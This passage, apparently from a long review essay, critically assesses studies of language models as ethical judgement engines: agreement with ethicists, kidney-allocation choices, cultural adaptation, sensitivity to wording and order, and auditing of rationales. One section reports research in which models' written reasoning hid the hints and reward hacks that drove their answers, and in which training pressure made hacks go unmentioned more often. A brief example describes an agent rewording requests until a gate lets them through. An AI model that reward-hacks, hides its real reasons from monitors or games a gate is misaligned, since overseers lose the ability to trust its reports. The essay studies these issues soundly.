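Both figures could be counts of scenarios, since 22 of the 30 scenarios is 73.3% and 26 of 30 is 86.7%. They could also be averages of modal shares, but that would be a bit of a coincidence. With 30 scenarios and 16 models, such an average is always a multiple of 1/480, and only one in sixteen of those multiples is also a multiple of 1/30. The chance that both figures would be is about 1 in 256.

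If the figures are counts, it is unclear what the researchers counted. They may have counted scenarios that passed some threshold, but they don't mention one. They probably didn't count scenarios with unanimous answers, because none of the four published scenarios has a unanimous choice of theory, so all four would have to be among the eight exceptions. If the figures are averages, the 26 other scenarios must have an average modal share of about 77% on theory, which is higher than the share in the wallet scenario, the highest of the published four.

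The paper's text also conflicts with its table. Migliarini and colleagues give the clerk and Wikipedia scenarios as examples where "all models agreed both on judgment and theory". In their table, 43.75% of the models used the most common theory in the clerk scenario and 50% did in the Wikipedia scenario, where one model also rejected the donation.

The data may still be correct. The researchers say they have released all the prompts, raw answers and scripts, so someone could settle the matter by recalculating both rates from the individual answers. Until then, 73.3% is weak support for the claim that models apply moral theories consistently. The claim about verdicts is better supported, because the published scenarios are consistent with the overall rate.

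### Did the models agree with the ethicists?

The study compares how united the models were with how united the experts were, not how often a model and an expert gave the same answer. To calculate a z-score for each scenario, the researchers took the group's modal share (the share that gave the most common answer), subtracted the group's average over all scenarios and divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much the shares vary. They averaged the z-scores for theory and verdict, then compared the models' result with the experts'.

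The paper lists five scenarios in which the models agreed with one another about as much as the experts did, and six in which both groups were divided. It takes this as a sign that the models disagree when a case is truly ambiguous, and that software could therefore escalate such cases to a person.

However, two groups' z-scores would match if the groups were equally united behind opposite answers. The experts' scores are also crude because there are only three experts, so the modal share can take only three values for theories and two for verdicts. Migliarini and colleagues state that the models showed "non-trivial agreement with experts", stronger on common types of case than on rare ones, but they don't give a rate of agreement.

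In the three scenarios with figures for both groups, the figures imply that a randomly chosen model and a randomly chosen expert would reach the same verdict 77% of the time on average, compared with only 56% for two randomly chosen experts. The model and the expert would always agree about the clerk, and would agree 65% of the time about Wikipedia and 67% of the time about the wallet.

A program that answers "yes" to everything would match a randomly chosen expert 78% of the time, slightly more often than the models do. Three scenarios are far too few to judge the models by, but they show why a test should include many actions that ethicists would reject.

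Another weakness is that the experts, listed in the acknowledgements as Simone Gozzano, Marco Segala and Massimiliano Palmiero, had ties to the study's scenarios or researchers. Gozzano and Segala had co-written the 2023 questionnaire from which the researchers adapted scenarios, including the clerk, the wallet and Wikipedia. Palmiero had worked with Migliarini and Inverardi, two of the researchers who tested the models, on the questionnaire on personality and ethics in the 2022 study by Alfieri and colleagues.

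Migliarini and colleagues describe the three as professors with extensive knowledge of applied ethics and philosophy. Their profiles on the Exosoul project's website suggest that ethics is not the main field of any of them. Simone Gozzano's profile lists philosophy of mind and metaphysics as main interests. Marco Segala is a professor of history of philosophy who works on post-Kantian philosophy, the history of science and the philosophy of music. Massimiliano Palmiero's profile lists mainly research on creativity, with work on digital ethics in recent years.

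These judges are not an independent check on the project, and they already knew some of the material, though their years of thinking about everyday moral choices may make them good judges of such choices. One would expect colleagues like these to agree more than strangers would, so their disagreement suggests a problem with the questions.

The most important limitation is that agreement does not show that a judgement is correct. The researchers acknowledge that their design "does not certify normative accuracy". Models may agree because they share a human bias, or because their developers trained them towards similar answers. The researchers also caution that the scenarios were short and lacked context, that the models could not ask for clarification, and that rewording the prompt could change the answers. They advise against using an engine as the sole decision-maker where law or safety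 is at stake.

These caveats about what follows from the models' agreement are reasonable, but they don't address the possibility that some of the agreement on theories is no better than chance.

### What would a stronger test look like?

A better version of the study would recruit a dozen or more ethicists from outside the project. It would include about as many actions they reject as accept, so that a program that always answers "yes" would score about 50%. Each model and each ethicist would judge every action under all three theories, which would remove the vague question about which theory applies. The study would report how often models match ethicists and how often ethicists match one another, with a chance-corrected coefficient for both.

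*MoReBench* recruited 53 experts in moral philosophy, about 64% of them with doctorates, for a set of 1,000 scenarios. The experts wrote a total of 23,018 criteria that good reasoning about the scenarios should meet, such as identifying a particular consideration, and gave each criterion a weight from −3 to +3. A second expert reviewed each scenario's list.

To check whether people could apply the criteria consistently, two experts independently graded answers by GPT-5, Claude Opus 4.1 and DeepSeek R1 to 100 scenarios. Their agreement was high (kappa 0.75), but it was about whether an answer met a given criterion, which is much easier to agree on than what is right. Experts also wrote good arguments for opposite conclusions in 30 cases. The two sets got almost the same average score (0.53 and 0.55), so the criteria did not favour either conclusion. This is appropriate for a test of reasoning,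 but it also suggests that, in hard cases, matching an ethicist's yes or no may be the wrong goal.

*MoReBench* has a separate set of 150 scenarios for which the experts wrote criteria strictly within one of five theories, including versions of the three that Migliarini and colleagues used. These scenarios can test whether a model can apply a given theory, rather than whether it picks the same one as other models.

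The scenarios should also be messier. *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026) compared people with six models, including GPT-4o, o1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In each of two experiments, nearly 600 members of the public compared pairs of answers on tasks such as identifying the morally relevant features of a case. In the first experiment, which used 12 published scenarios, every model did at least as well as non-experts on all five tasks.

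The second experiment used 12 new scenarios with less morally loaded language and with the relevant facts mixed in among irrelevant ones. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek V3 did significantly worse than non-experts at identifying the relevant facts, while GPT-4o, o1 and Llama 3.3 did about as well as non-experts. The Exosoul test used one-sentence scenarios, which have no irrelevant facts to sort through, so it did not test this skill.

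Professional philosophers did no better than non-experts in the second experiment. Training in philosophy may not help with everyday cases, or it may help in ways that members of the public don't recognise. Agreement with ethicists may therefore be a less demanding standard than it sounds, or at least one that is hard to measure.

Kilov and colleagues also compared their raters' agreement with a simulation of random choices. On average, 72% of raters preferred the same answer in the first experiment and 73% in the second, which was more than chance would explain. The margin was fairly small, since eight raters flipping coins would average 64%. Having 73% choose the same answer is much stronger evidence of agreement when there are 16 judges and three options.

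Newer models have done better on at least one comparison with philosophers. Zhu and Lazar (2026), in *Are LLMs Bad at Moral Reasoning?*, revisited *MoReBench*, in whose original tests the leading models of 2025 had fallen short. (Lazar also co-wrote the study with Kilov.) They argued that those tests were unfair because the philosophers had listed every consideration that mattered, while the models had written an ordinary answer and lost points for whatever they left out. So they had the models write lists of criteria, as the philosophers had, for 100 of the scenarios.

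Claude Opus 4.6's lists covered 89.0% of the philosophers' content, GPT-5.4's covered 88.0% and Gemini 2.5 Pro's covered 83.6%. The models' ordinary answers had covered only 68% to 72%. In a further comparison of 11 models, considerations found only in the models' lists outnumbered those found only in the philosophers' lists by more than two to one. This is decent evidence that current models can name most of what a philosopher would consider relevant, but weaker evidence that they can weigh those considerations and reach a sound verdict, as an ethical judgement engine must.

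The scores are also less impressive next to those of much smaller models. Llama 3.1 8B covered 86.2%, more than Gemini 2.5 Pro, and Llama 3.2 3B, which was also in the Exosoul test, covered 81.2%. Zhu and Lazar conclude that even small models have enough moral knowledge for the task. The scores might instead be high because a long list of sensible criteria will cover most of what a philosopher writes about almost any dilemma. A baseline would help here too. One could score a model's list for one dilemma against a philosopher's list for a different dilemma and see how far below 89% it falls.

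## Do the models judge contested cases as people do, and do their verdicts hold steady?

Almost everyone approves of handing in a lost wallet, so the Exosoul test reveals little about how models judge cases that divide people. *Who Gets the Kidney?* (Dickerson, Hosseini and colleagues, FAccT 2026) tested nine models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek R1, on a harder question. Two patients need a kidney, only one kidney is available, and whoever goes without will probably die within a year. The researchers compared the models' answers with choices that people had made in earlier studies.

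The human judgements came from ordinary research participants, and the patients were described only by short lists of attributes, with no tissue types or hospital rules. The results therefore have little bearing on transplant medicine, but they are a good test of how a model weighs one moral consideration against another.

### When one attribute outweighs the rest

The simplest experiment used 14 pairs of patients, each described by age, number of child dependents and drinks per day before diagnosis. Each model answered the full set 60 times. Where the two patients differed only in age or drinking, the models generally chose as most people did, favouring the younger patient or the lighter drinker. Their choices matched people's less well when the patients differed in dependents. Most people favoured the patient with more dependents, while Claude 3.5 Haiku favoured the patient with fewer.

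In a second experiment, the researchers combined three attributes into eight patient profiles. A patient was 30 or 70 years old, had one drink a month or five a day, and was either healthy or had skin cancer in remission. The human data came from 289 people who had judged all 28 possible pairs, and each model judged them 30 times.

All the models agreed with people about the two strongest candidates and the two weakest. For the candidates in between, people tended to put age ahead of drinking, but they might still choose an older patient over a young one who both drank heavily and had had cancer. Many models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku, put drinking ahead of age instead. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash did so most rigidly. Dickerson and colleagues write that these two "invariably" chose the lighter drinker, although the published win rates imply about 95% and 93% of the time. Both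 DeepSeek models were similarly rigid about age, choosing the younger patient in about 96% of cases.

Ranking values this way works like a dictionary, which puts every word beginning with A before every word beginning with B, whatever the other letters are. Philosophers often object to such rules because no amount of a lower-ranked good can make up for losing a little of a higher-ranked one. The experiment doesn't quite show that the models follow so strict a rule, since the gap between one drink a month and five a day is large. A model might well give a forty-year age difference more weight than a smaller difference in drinking.

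A third set of cases included some that earlier researchers had designed to be controversial. When one patient was better on every count, more than 90% of people typically agreed on the choice, and the models agreed with them. In several of the controversial cases, most models chose the patient whom most people had rejected. Unlike people, the models often did not treat having dependent children as making up for a record of serious crimes. They also gave more weight than people did to years of life gained and hours of work after the transplant, and less to time on the waiting list.

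The majority may be wrong in these cases, and it is easy to argue for saving the most years of life. But software that acts for people has to predict what they would choose, and a model's agreement with them in easy cases is poor evidence that it will agree with them in hard ones.

### An offer to flip a coin

In the 14-pair experiment, 17.3% of people's choices went against the majority. For the models, the figure ranged from 0.2% (Llama 3.3) to 6.2% (Claude 3.5 Haiku). That comparison omits Gemini 1.5 Pro, but the model's answers in the study's appendix imply a figure of 6% or 7%.

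These percentages measure only how much each model's answers varied, because the researchers compared them with that model's own most common answer. A model that always chose the patient most people rejected would score 0%.

It is also debatable whether the models should vary more. The 17.3% comes from different people with different views, whereas a model that answers 60 times is more like one person answering 60 times. Few people would want a judge to vary sentences at random to reflect the range of public opinion. The researchers reply that software in use often calls a single model over and over, so the public gets that model's spread of answers. This is a good reply where the engine interprets many users for their profiles, because users disagree and the engine gives nearly all of them the same reading. It is weaker for a gate, which should treat like cases alike.

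A model could be consistent and still indicate that a case is hard. To see whether the models would do so, the researchers added a third option, flipping a coin. People chose it fairly often across all the scenarios, while the models almost never did. Claude 3.5 Haiku chose it more than the other models but still far less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin with other ways to avoid choosing, such as "Both patients deserve the kidney" or "I need more information", and the models still rarely used them.

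*Who gets the kidney?* (Fetzer, 2026), a Penn State news article about the study, quotes Hosseini's suggestion that people flip coins "perhaps because they don't want to accept agency", so the choice may not reflect moral insight. Hesitation is still useful in software, because it is an obvious trigger for escalating a case to a person. But a pipeline that escalated cases only when one of these models gave an undecided answer would hardly ever escalate any.

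### Training on people's choices

The researchers also tried to correct the mismatch by fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on specific examples. In their data, 132 people had each judged 40 pairs of patients. The researchers trained four fairly small models on 30 of each person's choices, 3,960 in all, and had them predict the other ten.

| Share of choices predicted correctly | Two options, before | Two options, after | With coin, before | With coin, after |
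|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3% | 69.3% | 40.9% | 57.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9% | 73.6% | 45.9% | 59.4% |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0% | 76.7% | 45.2% | 65.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1% | 72.1% | 41.4% | 56.4% |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6% | – | 64.4% |

Before training, the models did only a little better than guessing between two options, which would be right half the time. Training helped a lot, but the best model only matched a decision tree, a flow chart of simple questions. The tree was trained on the same choices, used at most four questions to reach each answer, and had no language ability.

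A score of 77% is better than it looks, because one prediction can't match everyone's choice when people disagree. On the 14 fixed pairs, for example, someone who always predicted the majority's choice would have been right 82.7% of the time.

Hesitation was harder to teach. After training, the models did choose the coin, but more than 60% of their coin flips came in cases where the person had made a choice. They also missed more than 75% of the cases in which the person had flipped. Escalation triggered by these models would therefore interrupt people mostly over cases they found easy and leave out most of those they found hard. (The study also tried to get models to imitate individual respondents, with little success.)

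### Robots in four countries

The human data on kidneys came mainly from Western participants. In another FAccT study, *Auditing LLM-Governed Social Robots with Culture-Specific Moral Gradients*, Ng and Kasneci (2026) examined whether models adapt to the country in which they are supposedly working. They wrote nine scenarios in which a robot must decide whom to help first: many people or few, someone young or old, or someone of higher or lower status. GPT-4o, DeepSeek R1, Mistral Large and Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite made each decision 100 times under each of four prompt styles, in English for the United States, Chinese for China, Japanese for Japan and Spanish for Mexico. This produced 57,600 decisions.

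For comparison, the researchers used the Moral Machine experiment, in which about 2.3 million people worldwide decided whom a self-driving car should spare. People in all four countries leaned towards sparing the larger group, but Americans did so much more strongly than Japanese people. If a model follows such differences, it should favour the larger group more often in English than in Japanese. The model's score is the share of country pairs it put in the right order minus the share it put in the wrong order, with ties counted as neither. A perfect score is 1.

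The overall score was 0.086. Mistral Large scored 0.315, GPT-4o scored 0.009 and DeepSeek R1 scored slightly below zero. Much of the reason for the low scores is that the models' choices were rigid. In 52.4% of the combinations of model, scenario, country and prompt, the model made the same choice all 100 times, and two countries that both get 100% are tied.

This isn't obviously a failing. A robot that always helped the larger group would follow the general tendency in all four countries. Ng and Kasneci accept this but object that the robot ignores how strong that tendency is in each population. But it would be odd for a robot in Japan to reflect a weaker preference by occasionally helping the smaller group. The benchmark also fits poorly, since it concerns fatal car crashes and the robots are deciding about tutoring and ticket queues.

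The results on status are more worrying, because the problem can be seen without a benchmark. In the English scenarios, DeepSeek R1 favoured the higher-status person 3% of the time, while Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite did so 90% of the time. GPT-4o was inconsistent. It chose a homeless patient over a chief executive for a rehabilitation session every time in 9 of 16 conditions, but chose a celebrity over an ordinary traveller for a new ticket every time in 14 of 16. There was only one scenario of each kind, so some detail of the wording may explain the difference, but a robot's owner would probably want to know which rule the robot would follow.

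Telling the model which country it was in did not change the average score, and asking it to reason step by step lowered the score to −0.079. Adding short descriptions of how people in that country tend to choose raised the score to 0.319, but such descriptions give away part of the answer.

### The same patients in a different order

An engine whose values differ from its users' might at least be predictable. Dickerson and colleagues tested this by presenting the same 14 pairs of patients in different ways. They removed the model's memory of earlier questions, shuffled the questions, or described Patient B before Patient A.

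The variations changed a model's preference in between 0% and 43% of the pairs. Gemini 2.5 Pro never changed. GPT-4o changed on one pair in 14 under each variation. Claude 3.5 Haiku changed on 36% of the pairs without its memory, and on the same share when the patients swapped places. Gemini 2.0 Flash changed on 43% when the questions came in a new order, but on none when the patients swapped places.

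Nearly all the changes in verdict occurred in just seven pairs, those where the patients had different numbers of dependents. This was also the only attribute on which the models disagreed with people, and their verdicts on the others were steady.

Removing the models' memory of their earlier answers also changed their priorities among the eight profiles. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku switched from putting drinking ahead of age to putting age ahead of drinking. Given a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in similar health, Llama 3.3 and Gemini 1.5 Pro both chose whichever one the prompt called Patient A. Software usually makes a fresh call to the engine for each case, so results from one long conversation may not show how the engine will behave in use.

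The researchers also changed the temperature, which controls how random a model's choice of words is, from the default of 1 to 0 and 2. Most choices stayed the same, but six models reversed their answers to the same two questions at both 0 and 2. The labels on these questions appear to have been swapped in the data for the extra runs, since swapping them back would make the answers match the default ones almost perfectly. Randomness is an unlikely cause because it should not produce one answer at 0 and 2 and the opposite answer at 1. Temperature therefore probably mattered even less than the study reports, except at 2, where several models began to produce gibberish.

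### Wording, order and the word "no"

Everyday quarrels are closer to what an ethical profile has to cover than cases about kidneys are. Van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026), in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, took 2,939 such quarrels from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they were in the wrong. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5 72B judge who was at fault, then changed the text while keeping the conflict the same.

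Small edits, such as removing a sentence or changing the weather, altered 7.5% of the verdicts, which is roughly how many changed when the models judged the same text again (4% to 13%, depending on the model). Retelling the story from a different point of view altered 24.3%. This is a problem for the Exosoul pipeline, whose summarising step changes the point of view by turning a recording of the user's own activity into a sentence about "a traveler".

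The format of the prompt mattered most. When structured prompts differed in details such as whether the explanation came before the verdict, the models gave the same verdict only 67.6% of the time. The test sample had equal numbers of four kinds of verdict, including the rarer and more ambiguous ones, so agreement would probably be higher on an ordinary mix of cases.

Newer models seem steadier when the wording changes. Madur (2026), in *How Does Thinking Mode Change LLM Moral Judgments?*, gave 100 scenarios to Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSeek V3.1 and Qwen3.5, using a prompt that asked for much the same things as the Exosoul prompt. Ten of the scenarios had two wordings, and every model gave the same verdict on both for at least nine of the ten. Across three identical calls, the verdict varied on 0 to 7 of the 100 scenarios, depending on the model and its settings. The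 chosen theory varied on 4 to 22, so it is less reliable than the verdict as something to store in a profile.

The five models were unanimous on 79 scenarios. On the other 21, their agreement was close to chance (0.08 on a kappa-like scale). Madur selected these 21 because the models disagreed about them, so the low figure is unsurprising. But philosophers also dispute many of these cases, and on those the verdict depends heavily on which model a developer chose.

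The Exosoul prompt relies on a yes-or-no question, and the wording of such questions can change a model's answer. A model that answers "no" to "do you approve?" should answer "yes" to "do you oppose?". Huang (2026), in *Decomposing Yes-No Bias in LLM Moral Judgment*, tested ten recent models on 20 dilemmas, with about 1.35 million calls, and found that their answers were often inconsistent in this way. Claude Sonnet 4.5 with extended reasoning switched off scored −0.91, on a scale where −1 means answering "no" to every question. By varying the order of the options separately, Huang attributed −0.70 of this score to the word "no" and −0.21 to its position among the options.

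GPT-5.6-Luna looked almost free of this bias, at −0.08. Huang then replaced "yes" and "no" with neutral labels such as A and B, and varied which label stood for which answer. With these labels, Luna leaned towards affirming whatever the question proposed, by 0.42, so it would tend to approve when asked whether it approves and to oppose when asked whether it opposes. Claude Opus 5 had only small biases at its highest reasoning setting, but several at once with reasoning off. All 23 combinations of model and setting had at least one measurable bias, and newer models were not consistently better.

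Other results on order are just as mixed. *ABHBench* (2026) reports no significant order effect for most of the 2024 and 2025 models it tested, though OpenAI's o3 showed one in 9.6% of cases. In *Anatomy of LLM Sycophancy* (2026), 82.7% of model-question pairs produced the same answer in all 33 attempts, but order shifted GPT-5 mini's yes-or-no answers by up to 23.3 percentage points.

People's moral judgements also shift with wording and order, and according to *Do large language models rank moral values?* (2026), it remains unsettled whether these effects are larger in models. They matter more in an engine, though, because one prompt may decide millions of cases.

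### Steady when the facts change

A verdict can also be too stable. In *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025) changed a few words in each of 30 short moral scenarios to alter its meaning. The 374 participants rated either the original or the new versions from −4 (extremely unethical) to +4 (extremely ethical). Four models rated both versions: GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, Llama 3.1 70B and Centaur, a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments.

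The models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 or more on the original scenarios, but at only 0.46 to 0.64 on the new ones. People's average rating changed by 2.20 points per scenario, compared with 1.25 for Centaur, 1.18 for Llama, 0.75 for GPT-3.5 Turbo and 0.42 for GPT-4o mini.

| Change to the scenario | People's rating | GPT-4o mini's rating |
|---|---|---|
| Setting traps to kill stray cats → rats | −2.78 → +1.24 | −3.96 → −1.59 |
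| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him → to shave him | −2.94 → +0.48 | −3.90 → −3.82 |
| Campaigning to free wrongfully → rightfully convicted prisoners | +2.60 → −1.35 | +3.86 → +3.81 |
| Taking a shortcut in a marathon to win → running on the course to win | −2.51 → +1.22 | −3.80 → −3.90 |

GPT-4o mini gave running a marathon to win close to the most unethical rating possible. It may have treated the wording as an error and rated the more familiar version of the sentence, although the prompt included a warning that surprising words were not errors.

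The main finding of this experiment is that the models' answers changed too little when the facts changed. Dickerson and colleagues cite it as evidence of nearly the opposite, that small changes to a prompt can alter a model's answers. All four models rest on technology from 2024 or earlier, and current models may well read such sentences correctly. The experiment is still a reason to be wary of stability scores, because an engine that ignored half of each sentence would do very well on a test of rewording.

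### One call, one action

Dickerson and colleagues asked DeepSeek R1 to choose between two patients, a 32-year-old with two dependents and an 18-year-old with none. It chose the older patient in 35% of its 60 runs. A program that called the model only once would get one answer and no sign that the model often gives the other. Even with the temperature set to 0, R1 still chose the older patient in two runs out of ten.

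Calling the engine several times with the same prompt would reveal this sort of variation, but not a bias towards "no" or towards Patient A, which would affect every call in the same way. To detect a bias, the software has to vary the question by presenting the options in both orders, or by asking in separate calls whether the act is acceptable and whether it is unacceptable. If the answers conflict, the software can treat the case as undecided and escalate it, even if the model's answers expressed no doubt.

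Another remedy, from Huang, is to let the model state its decision in ordinary prose and have a second model translate that into a verdict. Two different translating models agreed on 99.3% of the statements that both scored. The results also correlated well (typically 0.87) with the tested models' ratings on numerical scales. This method requires an extra call per case and guards only against biases in the answer format. A developer worried about the marathon runner needs to change a fact that ought to matter and check that the verdict changes too.

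In a profile with hundreds of entries, random errors in the verdicts partly cancel out, but a bias towards "no" would make the user look worse with every entry. A gate acts on each verdict separately, so its errors don't average out. An agent may also try again after a refusal, describing the same purchase slightly differently each time. If each new description had an independent 5% chance of getting past the gate, at least one of ten attempts would succeed about 40% of the time.

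## Can the engine's judgements be audited, and are written rules easier to check?

A wrong verdict does less harm if somebody can find it and work out how it came about. Migliarini and colleagues list decision auditing as a use for their ethical interpreter because it gives rationales. But an auditor might want to know four things: what the software sent to the model and what the model returned, whether the same input would produce the same verdict again, whether the rationale describes what produced the verdict, and whether the verdict was right. Even a perfect record can contain a wrong verdict and a sensible rationale that played no part in producing it.

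### A log entry for one click

The log entry below is for the traveller who accepted all cookies. The scenario, three-part prompt and temperature (the randomness setting) come from the 16-model study. The other details, including the verdict, are fictional.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Time | 14 March 2026, 09:12:40 |
| Input | "A traveler accepts all cookies when buying a flight online." |
| Source of input | Screen recording 5512, summariser version 3 |
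| Prompt | Template 7 (theory, yes-or-no verdict, brief explanation) |
| Model | Model X, build of 1 February 2026 |
| Temperature | 0.2 |
| Theory | Deontology |
| Verdict | Not acceptable |
| Rationale | "Gives away personal data without checking how others will use it." |
| Effect | Privacy score in the user's profile: 3 → 2 |

The log entry shows what the engine received and returned, but not whether the input described the event fairly, because earlier steps in the pipeline wrote that input. If the traveller opened the cookie settings before giving up, only the screen recording would show it, so the reference to the recording may be the most useful line in the log. The recording is also the most intrusive item, and a company that keeps every recording for its auditors holds more sensitive data than the profile itself.

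Repeating a run requires details that are easy to leave out, such as the exact model version, because providers often release several versions under one name. The 16-model study lists the sizes of two different Mistral models in a single row, so readers can't tell from the paper which one was used. Temperature matters too. A model still picks its words partly at random at a temperature of 0.2, which Migliarini and colleagues describe as a deterministic setting, and some providers no longer let developers set the temperature at all.

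An auditor should therefore repeat the call many times and count how often the model returns the logged verdict. If 19 of 20 reruns also return "not acceptable", that verdict was typical of the model. If only 11 do, the verdict that lowered the traveller's privacy score was close to random.

The entry doesn't show whether the model answered "no" because of the careless handling of data, as the rationale suggests, or because it tends to answer "no" to questions like this one. It also doesn't show whether the traveller did anything wrong.

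### What a rationale can reveal

Rationales are at least quick to read. In the 16-model study, each model's average rationale was between about 8 and 21 words long, and the longer ones were no clearer. An auditor could read a few hundred in an hour.

Rationales are most useful to an auditor when something is wrong with them. In another scenario from the study, someone finds a USB stick in a café and plugs it into their laptop out of curiosity. If the model condemned this person for stealing the stick from a bag, an auditor reading the rationale would know at once that the model had added a fact. An error like this is good evidence of a problem, but a sound rationale is much weaker evidence that all is well, because a model can write a plausible reason for almost any verdict.

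Outliers aside, over 90% of the 180 explanations that Migliarini and colleagues sampled fitted the chosen theory. This is encouraging, but the sample's make-up is puzzling. The researchers describe it as six models by ten scenarios by three theories, but each model chose only one theory per scenario, so six models and ten scenarios should give 60 explanations. If they meant ten scenarios for each theory, each of the six models must have split its 30 choices equally among the three theories, which would be remarkable.

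Even a fit of 100% would show only that the label and the text match. The prompt sets the order as theory, verdict, then explanation, and a language model writes from beginning to end, so the explanation comes too late to influence the verdict. A model that reasons privately before it answers may have considered the same point earlier, but the explanation can't prove that it did.

A developer could ask for the explanation before the verdict, so that the explanation could affect it. But the engine would then judge somewhat differently, since van Nuenen and Sachdeva found that format changes like this one altered many verdicts.

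### Does written reasoning reflect the real reasons?

Many recent models write out their reasoning before they answer. Researchers call this reasoning faithful if it reflects what really led to the answer.

The usual test of a model's stated reasoning is to plant something in the prompt that shifts the answer, then check whether the reasoning mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues gave models worked examples in which the right answer was always A. The models then chose A more often on new questions, and their explanations almost never mentioned the pattern. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic added hints to test questions. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hints it used only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1's did so 39% of the time.

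The reasoning is still worth reading. In *CoT Monitoring*, OpenAI researchers had GPT-4o monitor a newer reasoning model for reward hacking, which means exploiting the grading instead of doing the task. GPT-4o detected this much better when it could read the model's reasoning than when it saw only actions and outputs. But the tasks were in programming, where cheating often takes some planning and the plan tends to appear in the reasoning. A one-word moral verdict takes no planning, so its real causes may be less visible there.

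Training can make a model's written reasoning less revealing. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on the model of that name, analyses a small training run, separate from any released model, that put pressure on the written reasoning as well as on the answers. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the results. Signs of reward hacking in the model's solutions rose by 26% over the run, while words about hacking in its reasoning fell by 61%. The share of hacks that the model never mentioned rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the signs track the real number of hacks, unmentioned hacks became about four times as common (1.26 × 36.4 / 11.2 ≈ 4.1). In a comparable run without pressure on the reasoning, mentions stayed roughly constant.

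Training an engine until its rationales satisfy reviewers risks the same outcome. The rationales would include fewer bad reasons, but the verdicts might still depend on those reasons as often as before.

Some reasoning may never become text. According to a TechCrunch report reposted in Slashdot's *OpenAI's New Reasoning Technique Alarms AI Safety Experts* (2026), OpenAI planned to use a technique called recurrent depth to have its Astra model reason partly outside the usual sequence of steps.

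### Reasoning that changes theory on the way

The log entry has a field for only one ethical theory, but models that reason at length rarely use the same one throughout. In *Understanding Moral Reasoning Trajectories in Large Language Models*, Huang, Kwak and An (2026) had GPT-5, Llama 3.3 70B and Qwen2.5 72B judge 1,200 scenarios in four written steps. Another model, GPT-OSS-120B, then divided 100 points among five ethical theories for each step. The theory with the most points changed in 55.4% to 57.7% of the moves from one step to the next, depending on the model. The same theory led in all four steps in only 16.4% to 17.8% of the judgements.

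A change in the leading theory can be a small change of emphasis. An even split would give each theory 20 points, and the leading theory typically got only about 35. The prompt may also have caused some of the changes, since its third step was to consider several perspectives, and all three models leaned towards utilitarianism there.

Mixing theories is not a fault in itself. In a separate experiment, six OpenAI models worked through 100 scenarios step by step. They gave the benchmarks' expected answer 60.8% of the time when they could mix theories freely, and 53.4% when the prompt restricted them to one. The lower figure is an average over all five theories, some of which were presumably a poor fit for the scenario. The Exosoul prompt is less restrictive because the model picks its own theory, but it still requires a verdict under that theory alone. A judgement logged as "deontology" may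 therefore have drawn on several theories.

An auditor might use another model to check the reasoning. Huang and colleagues used GPT-OSS-120B to grade whether each change of theory was justified. They called the score "faithfulness", although it measures whether the text supports the change, not whether the text reflects the real cause. Llama's average was 0.191 out of 1, but judgements with no changes automatically scored 1, and these made up 17.7% of Llama's judgements. They contribute 0.177 to the average, so the rest must have averaged less than 0.02, which means GPT-OSS-120B graded almost none of the changes as justified. Human annotators, by contrast, considered the changes justified in 94.4% of 90 assessments.

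People can also miss inconsistencies in reasoning. The annotators rated the overall coherence of the reasoning without seeing any theory labels, and gave almost identical average scores (81.2, 81.3 and 81.2 out of 100) to three groups that differed in how consistently they kept to a theory. Readers may not notice such differences or, as Huang and colleagues point out, a single score may be too coarse to reflect them.

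The researchers could also examine the internal numbers of Llama and Qwen. They trained a probe, a simple formula that predicts the mix of theories from these numbers. Its error was 16.8% to 22.2% lower than that of a baseline that used only which step it was. However, they took the numbers at the last word of each step, after the model had written the step, so the result may show only that the numbers reflect the text the model has just produced.

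Questioning the engine about an old verdict doesn't work well either. Huang and colleagues tried three kinds of persuasion on 40 judgements by the same two models. The models reported a change of mind in 68.3% of attempts when their reasoning had kept to one theory, and in 88.3% when it had not. Appeals to authority succeeded almost every time. If an auditor mentions that an expert disagrees, the model will probably agree with the expert, and the auditor will learn very little about the original verdict.

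### Auditing without trusting the rationale

An auditor can learn a lot from verdicts alone by changing one fact in a scenario and comparing the answers. Suppose the engine's logged rationale was that the traveller "had no real choice about tracking". The auditor can add a clearly visible "reject" button to the scenario and run each version 20 times. If the engine's answers don't change, the rationale was at best incomplete. If "not acceptable" falls from 19 answers to 4, the button matters, regardless of the rationale. A fall from 12 to 9 could easily be chance.

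An auditor needs several differently worded pairs of cases to be sure that the changed fact, rather than the phrasing, altered the judgement. The auditor also needs pairs in which the changed fact should make no difference, such as a train ticket instead of a plane ticket.

*TenetBench* (2026) applies a similar idea on a large scale. It contains 3,433 tasks that ask a model to breach a clause of a professional code, usually a Russian one, and each task has a harmless twin. Without the twins, a model that refused everything would look perfectly ethical. Most of the 14 combinations of model and reasoning mode handled requests to breach a code like ordinary work. Models complied best with clauses on confidentiality and worst with those on conflicts of interest and on procedure. The benchmark tests what models do when asked, so it bears only indirectly on an engine's verdicts, but the method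 could easily be adapted to test them.

The results also suggest that an auditor should hold the model version and reasoning mode fixed. A model's product line and generation affected its judgements more than its size did, so replacing an engine with its successor could change the judgements considerably. Switching on reasoning made two models follow the codes less, because they completed tasks they would otherwise have refused, often with a warning. The log should therefore include the reasoning mode along with the model version and the exact prompt.

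After each update, the developer can rerun a fixed set of test cases and count the changed verdicts. Some of those changes may not be due to the update. In van Nuenen and Sachdeva's study, models changed 4% to 13% of their verdicts when they judged the same text again, so a change of 8% after an update could be ordinary variation. The developer should therefore first run the old version twice to measure how much its verdicts vary.

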